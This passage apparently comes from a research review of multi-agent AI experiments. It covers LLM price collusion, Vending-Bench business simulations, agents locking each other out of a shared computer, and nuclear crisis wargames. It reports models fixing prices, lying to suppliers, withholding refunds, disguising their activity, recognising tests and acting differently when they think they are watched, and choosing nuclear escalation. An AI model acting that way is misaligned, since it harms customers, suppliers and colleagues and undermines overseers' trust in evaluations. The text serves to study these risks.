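| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

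The GPT sellers charged the highest prices but earned less than they would have under competition, because they drove so many customers away. In 4 of 20 Gemini runs, the sellers also priced too high. They all stayed at their opening price of 3.00, which earned them less than half the competitive profit, and described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Customers in these markets were worse off than under a successful cartel.

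Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, with one writing in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion, but sellers with identical costs would also match prices under perfect competition, and Anthropic didn't state in its post how far above cost the prices were. Agents running simulated vending machines have also used messages to form cartels.

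Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that sellers could drift into high prices without a channel for colluding or any instruction to do so. They found a similar pattern in a queue for cheap computing time, where two agents could end up favouring each other and delaying the other agents.

### Do more capable agents collude more?

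Language models collude much faster than Q-learners. In Lee's markets, Claude agents settled on a price within 15 periods. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 took about 195 periods on average.

Some competence seems necessary for tacit collusion. When Fish and colleagues had five models each set prices in a market with no rivals, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three runs, and the other four never did. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared nine model families and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in more than 98% of rounds, while small open models mostly priced below it. One of them, Llama-3.1 8B, sold below cost most of the time under one prompt. But the threshold may be low. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*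 (2026) reports that a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters was enough for tacit collusion and that larger versions behaved similarly.

Beyond that threshold, the trend is unclear. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, using the prompt that had brought GPT-4 close to the monopoly profit. The newer model still colluded, but less successfully. Its average price of 1.79 was well above the competitive level, but its profit gain was only 43%.

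In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, two DeepSeek agents told to maximise long-run profit charged about 1.80, which was 22% above the competitive price of 1.47. Two agents using the newer GPT-5-mini took slightly longer to settle and charged 2.31, or 57% above the competitive price. This higher price probably did not make their collusion more effective, because it was likely above what even a cartel would charge. The competitive price was the same as in Calvano and colleagues' market. If demand was also the same, each GPT-5-mini seller earned about 24, compared with about 33 for each DeepSeek seller and 22 under competition.

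A better-informed rival can also undermine collusion. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model that was holding its price high with an algorithm that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. The algorithm charged slightly less than the language model and took 71% of the combined profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped holding its price high, and both prices fell sharply.

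### What lowers prices

Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers in several ways to see what would disrupt collusion. A patient agent is told to maximise long-run profit, and a short-sighted one immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price relative to competitive level, DeepSeek-R1 | Price relative to competitive level, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
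| Only one can see the other's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | +8% | Not tested |
| Three patient agents | +36% | Not tested |
| Four patient agents | +11% | Not tested |
| Five patient agents | +3% | Not tested |
| Two patient agents told not to collude | Not tested | −29% |

Both models charged less when the sellers differed from each other, but GPT-5-mini still charged at least 36% too much. Pairing the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a 14-billion-parameter version hardly changed the price, although the pair took more than twice as long to settle. Adding sellers eventually lowered DeepSeek's prices, but Lee's four Claude sellers still achieved most of the monopoly gain, so having more sellers is not a dependable safeguard.

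Limiting what agents know about their rivals looks more promising. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, language models that saw every past price, including the rival's, kept prices high even when the goods were identical. Models that saw only summaries of their own results and revised their plans every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. In separate tests, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects, though results varied widely between runs. This fits the theory, because an agent that can't see a price cut can't easily punish it. However, shops have to show prices to customers, so hiding them from rivals would be difficult.

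Firms may sometimes choose the more competitive design anyway. Against four standard learning algorithms, the language model with summarised information took 71–72% of the combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting. But if both firms chose this design, they would earn less than if both used the one that keeps prices high.

Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. It lowered GPT-5-mini's price to 1.04, which is probably close to cost, but a firm has little reason to add an instruction that removes nearly all its profit. Huang and colleagues found that warnings were often not enough when collusion was still profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied firms that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. According to Lee's summary, external enforcement reduced collusion in that setting, but a prohibition in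 the prompt did not.

Regulators could also test agents before or after firms deploy them. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities demand access to suspect pricing algorithms and run them in a simulated industry, which they could never do with human managers. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* proposes certifying agents that make market decisions. Such tests would have to include the information each agent receives and the rivals it is likely to meet. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers came closer to the monopoly profit than four sellers of either kind, so an agent that passed a test against copies of itself could still collude with a competitor's agent.

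## Simulated businesses and the effect of changing the training

The sellers in the pricing experiments could do little except set prices. An agent that runs a whole business also negotiates with suppliers, answers complaints and writes to competitors, so it has many more ways to make money at someone else's expense. Its suppliers and customers are bystanders, a group mostly missing from the language-model games.

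### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a test of this kind. The San Francisco start-up gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, keep the machine stocked, set prices and deal with complaints. Its score is its bank balance at the end. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

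In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same site and compete for the same customers, who almost always buy whatever is cheapest. The agents can email one another, trade goods and transfer money. In a July 2026 round, they knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which model ran each machine, because the agents had human pseudonyms. They could also report one another to the site's management. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says that every report got the same automatic reply and led to no action.

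Each agent is instructed to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" by the end of the simulated year. This is an almost pure example of a narrow instructed objective, and a model could easily interpret it as permission to cheat.

People disagree about how much that excuses. An honest person can bluff at poker, and a model might reasonably treat the vending business as a game too. But poker players have all agreed to a game that involves bluffing, whereas the instruction includes nothing about lying. Many people told to make as much money as possible would still pay the refunds they owed. The wording also can't explain why some models cheat much more than others given the same instruction.

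### The models of 2026

In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business alone for a year and finished with an average of $8,018, according to the website Claude World. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had made just under $5,500, Futurism reported. Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers and left refunds unpaid. In the Arena, where it competed against three rivals, it formed a price cartel with them.

Its successor, Opus 4.7, behaved in much the same way and earned more, averaging $10,937 when it operated alone. When it bargained with suppliers, it invented quotes from their competitors. It received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none of them.

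OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena, with far less misconduct. It quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer. Its only questionable behavior was taking part in price cartels.

Opus 4.8 followed in May. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model no longer lied or tried to gain power over rivals. The model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models. In one run it considered whether it might be reported for collusion, decided that the rules allowed it, agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also told a competitor that had undercut the agreed price that it and its partner had larger reserves and would outlast the competitor in a price war. In theory, threats like this can hold a cartel together, and agents with email can make them openly.

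However, Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models when it played alone, and it lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

Some of the earlier behaviour returned in June with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model falsely told a supplier that another distributor had offered a lower price. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 finished last and was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did, although it had joined cartels in its earlier games.

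In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive but not firm. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and each was more than twice as likely to be about coordination, so it sent at least twelve times as many coordination emails.

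In July, Claude Opus 5 competed in a business simulation against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 invented rival bids when negotiating with suppliers. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and dividing up the products. It also broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi.

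The broken truces are less damning than they look, because an agent that abandons an agreement to keep prices high deceives its rival but gives customers cheaper drinks. Keeping every such promise would have made the agent a more reliable partner but left customers paying more.

Customers lost money when things went wrong. Opus 5 paid them $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty.

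Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the price agreements had stopped by September, but all three models still deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. xAI's Grok 4.7 sometimes received the same shipment twice and adopted a written policy of not telling the supplier.

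The absence of cartels in September may partly reflect which models were playing, since a cartel needs one player to propose it and another to accept. In the June games, no cartel would have formed without Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 would have shown no misconduct if its only opponent had been GPT-5.5. A model's record in the Arena therefore depends partly on its opponents.

### Does misconduct pay?

The table gives average balances from the single-player test, which are easier to compare than Arena results because the opponents don't change. A dash marks an unreported result.

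| Model | Average balance alone | Price agreements | Suppliers | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Lied to them | Left unpaid |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Invented quotes | Paid none |
| GPT-5.5 | – | In some games | Quoted real prices | Paid all |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Much less than Opus 4.7 | Yes, but fewer | No deception found | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Yes, and proposed them | Invented a quote | – |
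| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes, with 11 broken truces | Invented bids | $8.54 in six Arena games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Broke two truces | – | $655 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | None | Faked price histories | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None | Hid duplicate shipments | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Kept unpaid goods | – |

Cheating does not seem to have been the key to success, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both beat Claude models that cheated more. Refunds were also cheap. If the $655 covers the same six games, GPT-5.6 Sol spent about $109 a game on refunds, or 1.5% of what it finished with. Opus 5 avoided nearly all of that expense but still came second.

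Among Anthropic's models, misconduct and earnings seem more closely connected. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 earned the most and cheated freely, while Opus 4.8 behaved best and was among the lowest earners. Fable 5 is an exception because it behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and still lost to it in the Arena. The same training may make a model both better at business and less honest, even if the dishonesty itself earns very little.

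Later OpenAI models also give less reason for optimism than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol while keeping goods it had not paid for. Nobody has shown how much keeping those goods contributed to its earnings. Researchers could test this directly by running the same model with the usual prompt and again with an added rule against deceiving anyone, then comparing the balances.

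The small number of runs limits all these comparisons. Opus 5 finished an average of $245 ahead of Opus 4.7 when each played alone, but Andon Labs gives margins of $2,094 and $1,181 for the two averages. In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of its four Arena games. If three players were evenly matched, one of them would win at least three of four games about a third of the time. GPT-6 Sol's higher average in the solo test makes luck a less likely explanation for its wins.

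Refunds also show that concern for others' welfare differs from honesty. An agent that cared about a customer 90% as much as about itself would still keep a $3 refund, because it would value the customer's gain at $2.70 and its own loss at $3. In the craft world, by contrast, a tiny weight on the other worker's welfare was enough to make the agent return the key, because one extra step spared that worker a large loss. So a model that refunds every customer is probably following a rule about paying what it owes. Adding a modest concern for customers to a model like Opus 5 might not change what it does with their emails.

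### Removing the business training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published when the model was released, gives the most direct evidence about where the misconduct came from. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding agents that try to cheat or manipulate it. The company found that this training had unintentionally contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out for Opus 4.8.

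The lies to suppliers and customers then disappeared from Vending-Bench, but Opus 4.8 was much easier to cheat. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run, a supplier talked it into paying more than $9,000 for a "membership", which is more than Opus 4.6 had typically made in a year. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

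Most of the experiments with language models vary the prompt or compare models from different developers. In this case the objective in the prompt stayed the same while the developer changed the training, and the behaviour changed. An instruction to maximise profit therefore doesn't determine how an agent will treat people, which also depends heavily on its earlier training.

The two lessons might have been learned together. If an agent practises among swindlers and is rewarded for profit, distrusting what others tell it and lying to them both raise its reward, so training would strengthen both habits. Anthropic has not confirmed that this happened, and its account of the vending tests gives no figures for the size of the effect.

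Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 also differ in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 in settings unrelated to business. For example, overconfidence fell tenfold on one test. Whatever produced those improvements could also have reduced the lying in Vending-Bench. To isolate the effect of the business training, Anthropic would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in whether they received it.

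The drop in earnings also had causes other than honesty. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. It priced Coke well above its competitors and, citing "premium positioning", refused to lower the price when sales stopped. At the highest reasoning setting, it also wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. This filled its working memory faster, so the software had to summarize earlier material more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects that this made the model lose track of things. With less reasoning it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 had already won while paying its refunds and quoting real prices, which shows that an agent can be both honest and commercially skilled.

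Behaviour improved, but not completely. According to Anthropic, Andon Labs found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the concerning conduct seen in other recent models. However, Andon Labs includes price-fixing in that conduct and reports that the model still fixed prices.

The model's apparent motives are also less reassuring than its conduct. When it turned down a shady deal, it usually seemed to fear the consequences. In one case it called collusion "risky and probably against the rules" and gave no other reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, tended to refuse on the ground that integrity mattered more than short-term gain. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model acts, but an agent that behaves well only from fear of punishment would probably behave worse once it noticed that management never responds to messages.

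Anthropic said in May that it was working on training to improve the model's business ability while keeping it ethical. Fable 5 came out less than two weeks later. Some of the deception that had decreased from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 returned in Fable 5, which still earned much less than Opus 4.7. It is unclear whether the new training contributed to these results.

In July, according to TechFeed, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Days later, reports appeared that it had invented bids and left refunds unpaid. Both findings could be accurate, since a model may be honest with the people it works for and deceive those it trades with on their behalf. General tests of honesty may therefore miss this kind of deception.

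### Training models to win an audience

Anthropic removed competitive training and saw less dishonesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead optimised language models for competitive success, then measured what else changed. Their models wrote sales pitches for simulated customers, campaign messages for simulated voters and social media posts for simulated users.

| Setting | Competitive gain | What increased alongside it |
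|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The models became more deceptive even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. The two researchers call this result "Moloch's Bargain", meaning that the models compete more successfully but become less aligned.

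These percentages are relative to how often the models did such things before training. An increase of 188.6% means that disinformation nearly tripled, which would be alarming if it had started at 10% of posts but less so if it had started at 1%. Deception and success rose together, but the results don't show that deception caused the success. Training may have improved the models' success by making their messages livelier and more specific, and inventing details is an easy way to make a message specific.

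Deception is likely to spread under this kind of training whenever the audience can't check what it is told. The simulated customers rewarded pitches they found convincing, and a false claim can be as convincing as a true one. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, accuracy collapsed when payment didn't depend on it and rose when mistakes were expensive. Letting buyers test a product before paying, or get their money back afterwards, would presumably weaken the incentive to lie about it. These measures would do little on social media, where a false post can do harm even if the reader loses nothing.

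Elections also resemble an arms race. If every campaign optimised its model in this way, the gains would largely cancel out, but voters would still be exposed to the extra disinformation.

El and Zou's instructions to be truthful failed under pressure from training, but an instruction did help in a separate test of how AI managers treat other AI agents. In that test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst escalation in every model tested, TechRepublic reports. An instruction may work well on a finished model but less well on one whose further training rewards it for ignoring the instruction. A firm that keeps optimising its sales agent on completed sales runs this risk, and may need to keep checking the agent's honesty.

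### Agents that know it is a simulation

Many of the models noticed that their vending business wasn't real, which affects what we can infer from their behaviour. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only "part of the simulation anyway". If that was its real reason, it might have paid a real person. In other cases it called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs found that Fable 5 rationalised misconduct in this way more than any other model it had tested.

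Oddly, Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model was sensitive to how easy an offence was to detect rather than how much harm it did, since an informal understanding about prices is harder to spot than outright fraud. The company warns against reading too much into one evaluation. Another possible explanation is that models have seen more training examples in which insurance fraud is plainly wrong.

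Awareness of being tested can also make a model look better than it is. Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about what punishments the designers might have programmed into the simulation, and avoided misconduct for that reason. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Opus 4.8 distinguished real work from synthetic copies of the same tasks 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. When Anthropic tried to suppress the model's internal signs of test awareness, its behaviour changed only modestly, which is somewhat reassuring. But those experiments did not use the vending business, where the incentive to cheat is unusually strong.

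The problem has become worse with newer models. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled the paper about it, including how the simulation calculates sales from prices. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, describes a model that spent the simulated year looking for traps. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. It was partly right, since the benchmark does include suppliers who cheat or go out of business and customers who suddenly demand refunds. But it bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. It came twelfth on the leaderboard, even though it was one of the most capable models available. Its score is a poor measure of how well it could run a business. If it had refunded every customer in the simulation, that would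 have been equally poor evidence of how it would treat real customers.

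## Agents with incompatible tasks and simulated crises

The vending agents competed because each had to make money from the same customers. Agents doing ordinary office work can also come into conflict if their users make requests that can't all be met. In other experiments, researchers have put language models in charge of simulated rival states, some with nuclear weapons, to see whether crises would turn into wars.

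### Three agents and one program

Anthropic tested the office version in August 2026, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert the same Python program, which ran on a shared computer, into a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran 120 of these episodes for each model.

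Each agent could finish its job only by replacing the others' work. Nobody had told the agents to compete, but with every model Anthropic tried, they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid one another's work, disguised their own activity and locked one another out of the shared computer.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: an agent locked the others out.
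- Withdrawal: all but one agent refused to continue.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down.
- No settlement within the four hours.

Mythos 5, one of the newest models in the test, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In the more successful runs, agents worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions. They apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in.

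Much of the fighting therefore looks like a misunderstanding. In the bargaining account of conflict, a lack of information can prevent a deal that both sides would prefer, and these agents lacked the most basic information about one another. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did badly because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. Researchers could test this explanation by telling all three agents about the conflicting instructions at the start. If the agents still fought, misunderstanding could not be the main cause.

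### Skill without concern for others

The truce rate does not show every use of force. In some runs, Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview first ended the conflict by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Since 98% of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce, that figure must include nearly all of its runs of this kind.

Anthropic concludes that concern for others is separate from skill, and that a more capable model can use force sooner. An agent that is good at managing a computer is also good at shutting a rival out of it. The categories mix skill with concern for others. For example, an episode counts as unsettled if an agent keeps trying and failing to lock its rivals out. If that agent were more skilful but no more considerate, the episode would end by force.

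Reversing a lockout also helps only when the damage can be undone. An agent can restore a colleague's access to a computer, but if a delivery agent blocked a rival's van all afternoon, unblocking it would not recover the lost time.

One Mythos Preview agent recognised that shutting out the other agents was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would make the program unusable. Outside a test, such a program would have users, who might prefer a quick victory by any of the three agents to a truce after two hours. Anthropic categorised how the agents treated one another, but not the effects on anyone who depended on the program.

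### What a truce can cost the user

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict with a contest over which language made the program perform best. The agent assigned Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win, and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their tasks.

This solved a problem that often makes bargaining fail, since the losers kept their word. But they also abandoned their users' instructions. If two delivery agents settled a dispute over a charger this way, the losing firm's agent would have given up the charger in a contest designed by the firm's rival. Stopping to ask a human is safer, but it leaves every task unfinished until someone with authority over all of them replies.

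Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), expects this kind of conflict to become more common as developers train agents more intensively to finish tasks, because over-eager agents could turn small mistakes in their instructions into fights. He also describes a trade-off between making agents hard to exploit and having them avoid unnecessary conflict. An agent that is too trusting can be exploited, as when Opus 4.8 paid fraudulent vending suppliers.

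The experiment largely did not test this trade-off, because all three agents were copies of the same model. When a Mythos 5 agent offered a truce, the other two were usually inclined to accept it. An agent from another developer might agree to stand down and then finish its own conversion while the others waited.

### Eight nations in 2024

The first crisis simulations used much weaker models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of a model each ran a nation for 14 simulated days. The nations were simplified versions of real ones, and some wanted to change the world order. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences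 and did not tell them that it was a simulation.

The table gives results from the neutral scenario, in which nobody had attacked anyone beforehand. Each row averages ten runs.

| Model | Violent non-nuclear actions, share of all actions | Nuclear actions, share of all actions | Nuclear actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 1.2 |
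| Llama-2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 20.4 |

Even at 0.21%, GPT-3.5's nuclear rate amounts to more than one nuclear action per fortnight in a world that began at peace. In one case, a nation run by GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack on a rival that had just acquired nuclear weapons. The model reasoned that the attack would remove the threat, which is the logic of preventive war.

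GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5 and much less violent. GPT-4 Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, was the most violent. This training therefore seems to have mattered more than general ability, although Rivera and colleagues also had to give the base model a shorter record of past events.

Rivera and colleagues also found signs of an arms race. Military capacity rose steadily with every model in every scenario, even though nations could disarm, and disarming would have improved their political stability and their standing abroad. They speculate that the models equated military spending with security. But in an arms race each side arms because the other does, and a rise in every nation isn't enough to show that. The same pattern would appear if the models treated military spending as normal for governments. Checking whether nations armed faster after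 their rivals did would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 longer games between two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played one another and copies of themselves. A turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next action.
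2. It chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
3. The game revealed both actions at once. The side with the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.
4. If an action was at the nuclear level, there was a 5–15% chance that an "accident" would replace it with a more extreme one.

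In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening the other's cities. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical use or above | Threat to cities or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
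| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures somewhat overstate what the models chose to do. The threats to cities rank above tactical strikes, so a model that only made such a threat also counts in the first column. The figures also include accidents. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident made its chosen action more extreme. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war, and it did so once.

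The models differed greatly under the same rules. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished their game in seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had signalled, but its more extreme actions often went further than its signals.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. But the deadline games also had different stories. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

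No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing, which Payne finds alarming. But the rules gave the models little reason to concede. Milder actions tended to lose territory, one side's gain was the other's loss, and civilian deaths did not affect who won. In several scenarios, backing down would also make allies defect or encourage other challengers. This scoring leaves almost no deals that benefit both sides, so the game can't show whether the models would have found one.

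Nor can the games show an arms build-up, because the two sides started with fixed forces that combat could only wear down.

### The rules of the game or the models

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a small test suggesting that a simulation's rules contribute to escalation. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states run by language models, and let the models describe their own moves instead of choosing from a list. When both states set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the crisis led to nuclear use. Each version had only a few runs, and they say they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. If the goals explain it, crisis simulations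 support the worry about narrow instructed objectives but provide much less evidence of how aggressive the models are without them.

Models also rarely choose to use nuclear weapons when they answer a single question with no opponent and no score. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models many variations of 76 crisis scenarios and asked them to recommend one of five options. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear use or nuclear threats ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

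Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises because the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of games. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in opponents, scoring and models. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation.

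Jensen and colleagues also added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. This increased the rate of nuclear threats and use by 4 to 8 percentage points in three models and had no significant effect on the other five. So alarming language alone probably doesn't explain Payne's results. Chance may explain some of the differences between his games, since he ran only 21 of them across seven scenarios. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

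*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models care about the people they would kill. A model advises a nuclear-armed state whose leaders expect to win. The opponent has no nuclear weapons, so a launch guarantees victory without retaliation. For some of the nine models, the table gives the percentage of 30 runs in which the model launched.

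| Model | Losing | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A state that is already winning gains almost nothing from a launch, so even slight concern for the victims should prevent one. GPT-5.2 launched every time. Opus launched only when it was losing, as if it gave the victims some weight but less than it gave to winning. However, the prompt presented the task as an academic game and never mentioned civilians, so a model could reasonably have thought that nobody would be hurt. Launch rates also did not simply rise or fall with capability. Among the three Claude models, Sonnet launched most often in all three situations, although Opus is more capable and Haiku is less capable.

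The restraint also depended on language. When Sonnet was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs but in no Japanese runs. In a separate test with an English prompt, telling Sonnet to reason in Japanese instead of English reduced launches from 93% to 37%. Touchent found that Sonnet's Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral consequences and lost lives, neither of which appeared in the prompt.

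### Comparisons with people

Few studies test people in the same games, though the comparison would be useful. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the briefings and choices that groups of US students had received in four crisis exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of decisions in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The results would be more informative if the study also reported how often two groups of students agree.

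Models and students both took more severe actions in the second round, and the students were about in the middle of the range. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, so a planner who read only the explanations could miss the escalation. In an earlier US–China wargame that Jensen and colleagues cite, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

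O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, had people and language models play a game of conquest in which each player had a secret objective and could make private, non-binding deals. People were significantly less reliable partners than the models. They also bargained harder, accepting 56% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 68% for the models. Some of the broken promises in simulations may therefore be normal for this kind of game rather than a failing specific to AI.

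### From a role to a job

None of these researchers trained their agents to fight. The models had the dispositions their developers had given them, and the conflict came from the roles or tasks. In the crisis games, it is therefore hard to separate a model's own tendencies from its performance of a role. Payne's profile of one of the two leaders, for example, describes him as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so a model that makes wild threats in this role may be playing it well. Payne replies that each model kept its distinctive style whichever side it played. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that any of them would behave this way without the role.

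Anthropic's agents had a routine programming job rather than a character to play, and they took real actions on a test computer, so their behaviour is a better guide to what deployed agents might do. They had enough control over the shared computer to lock one another out, but a company could withhold that control.

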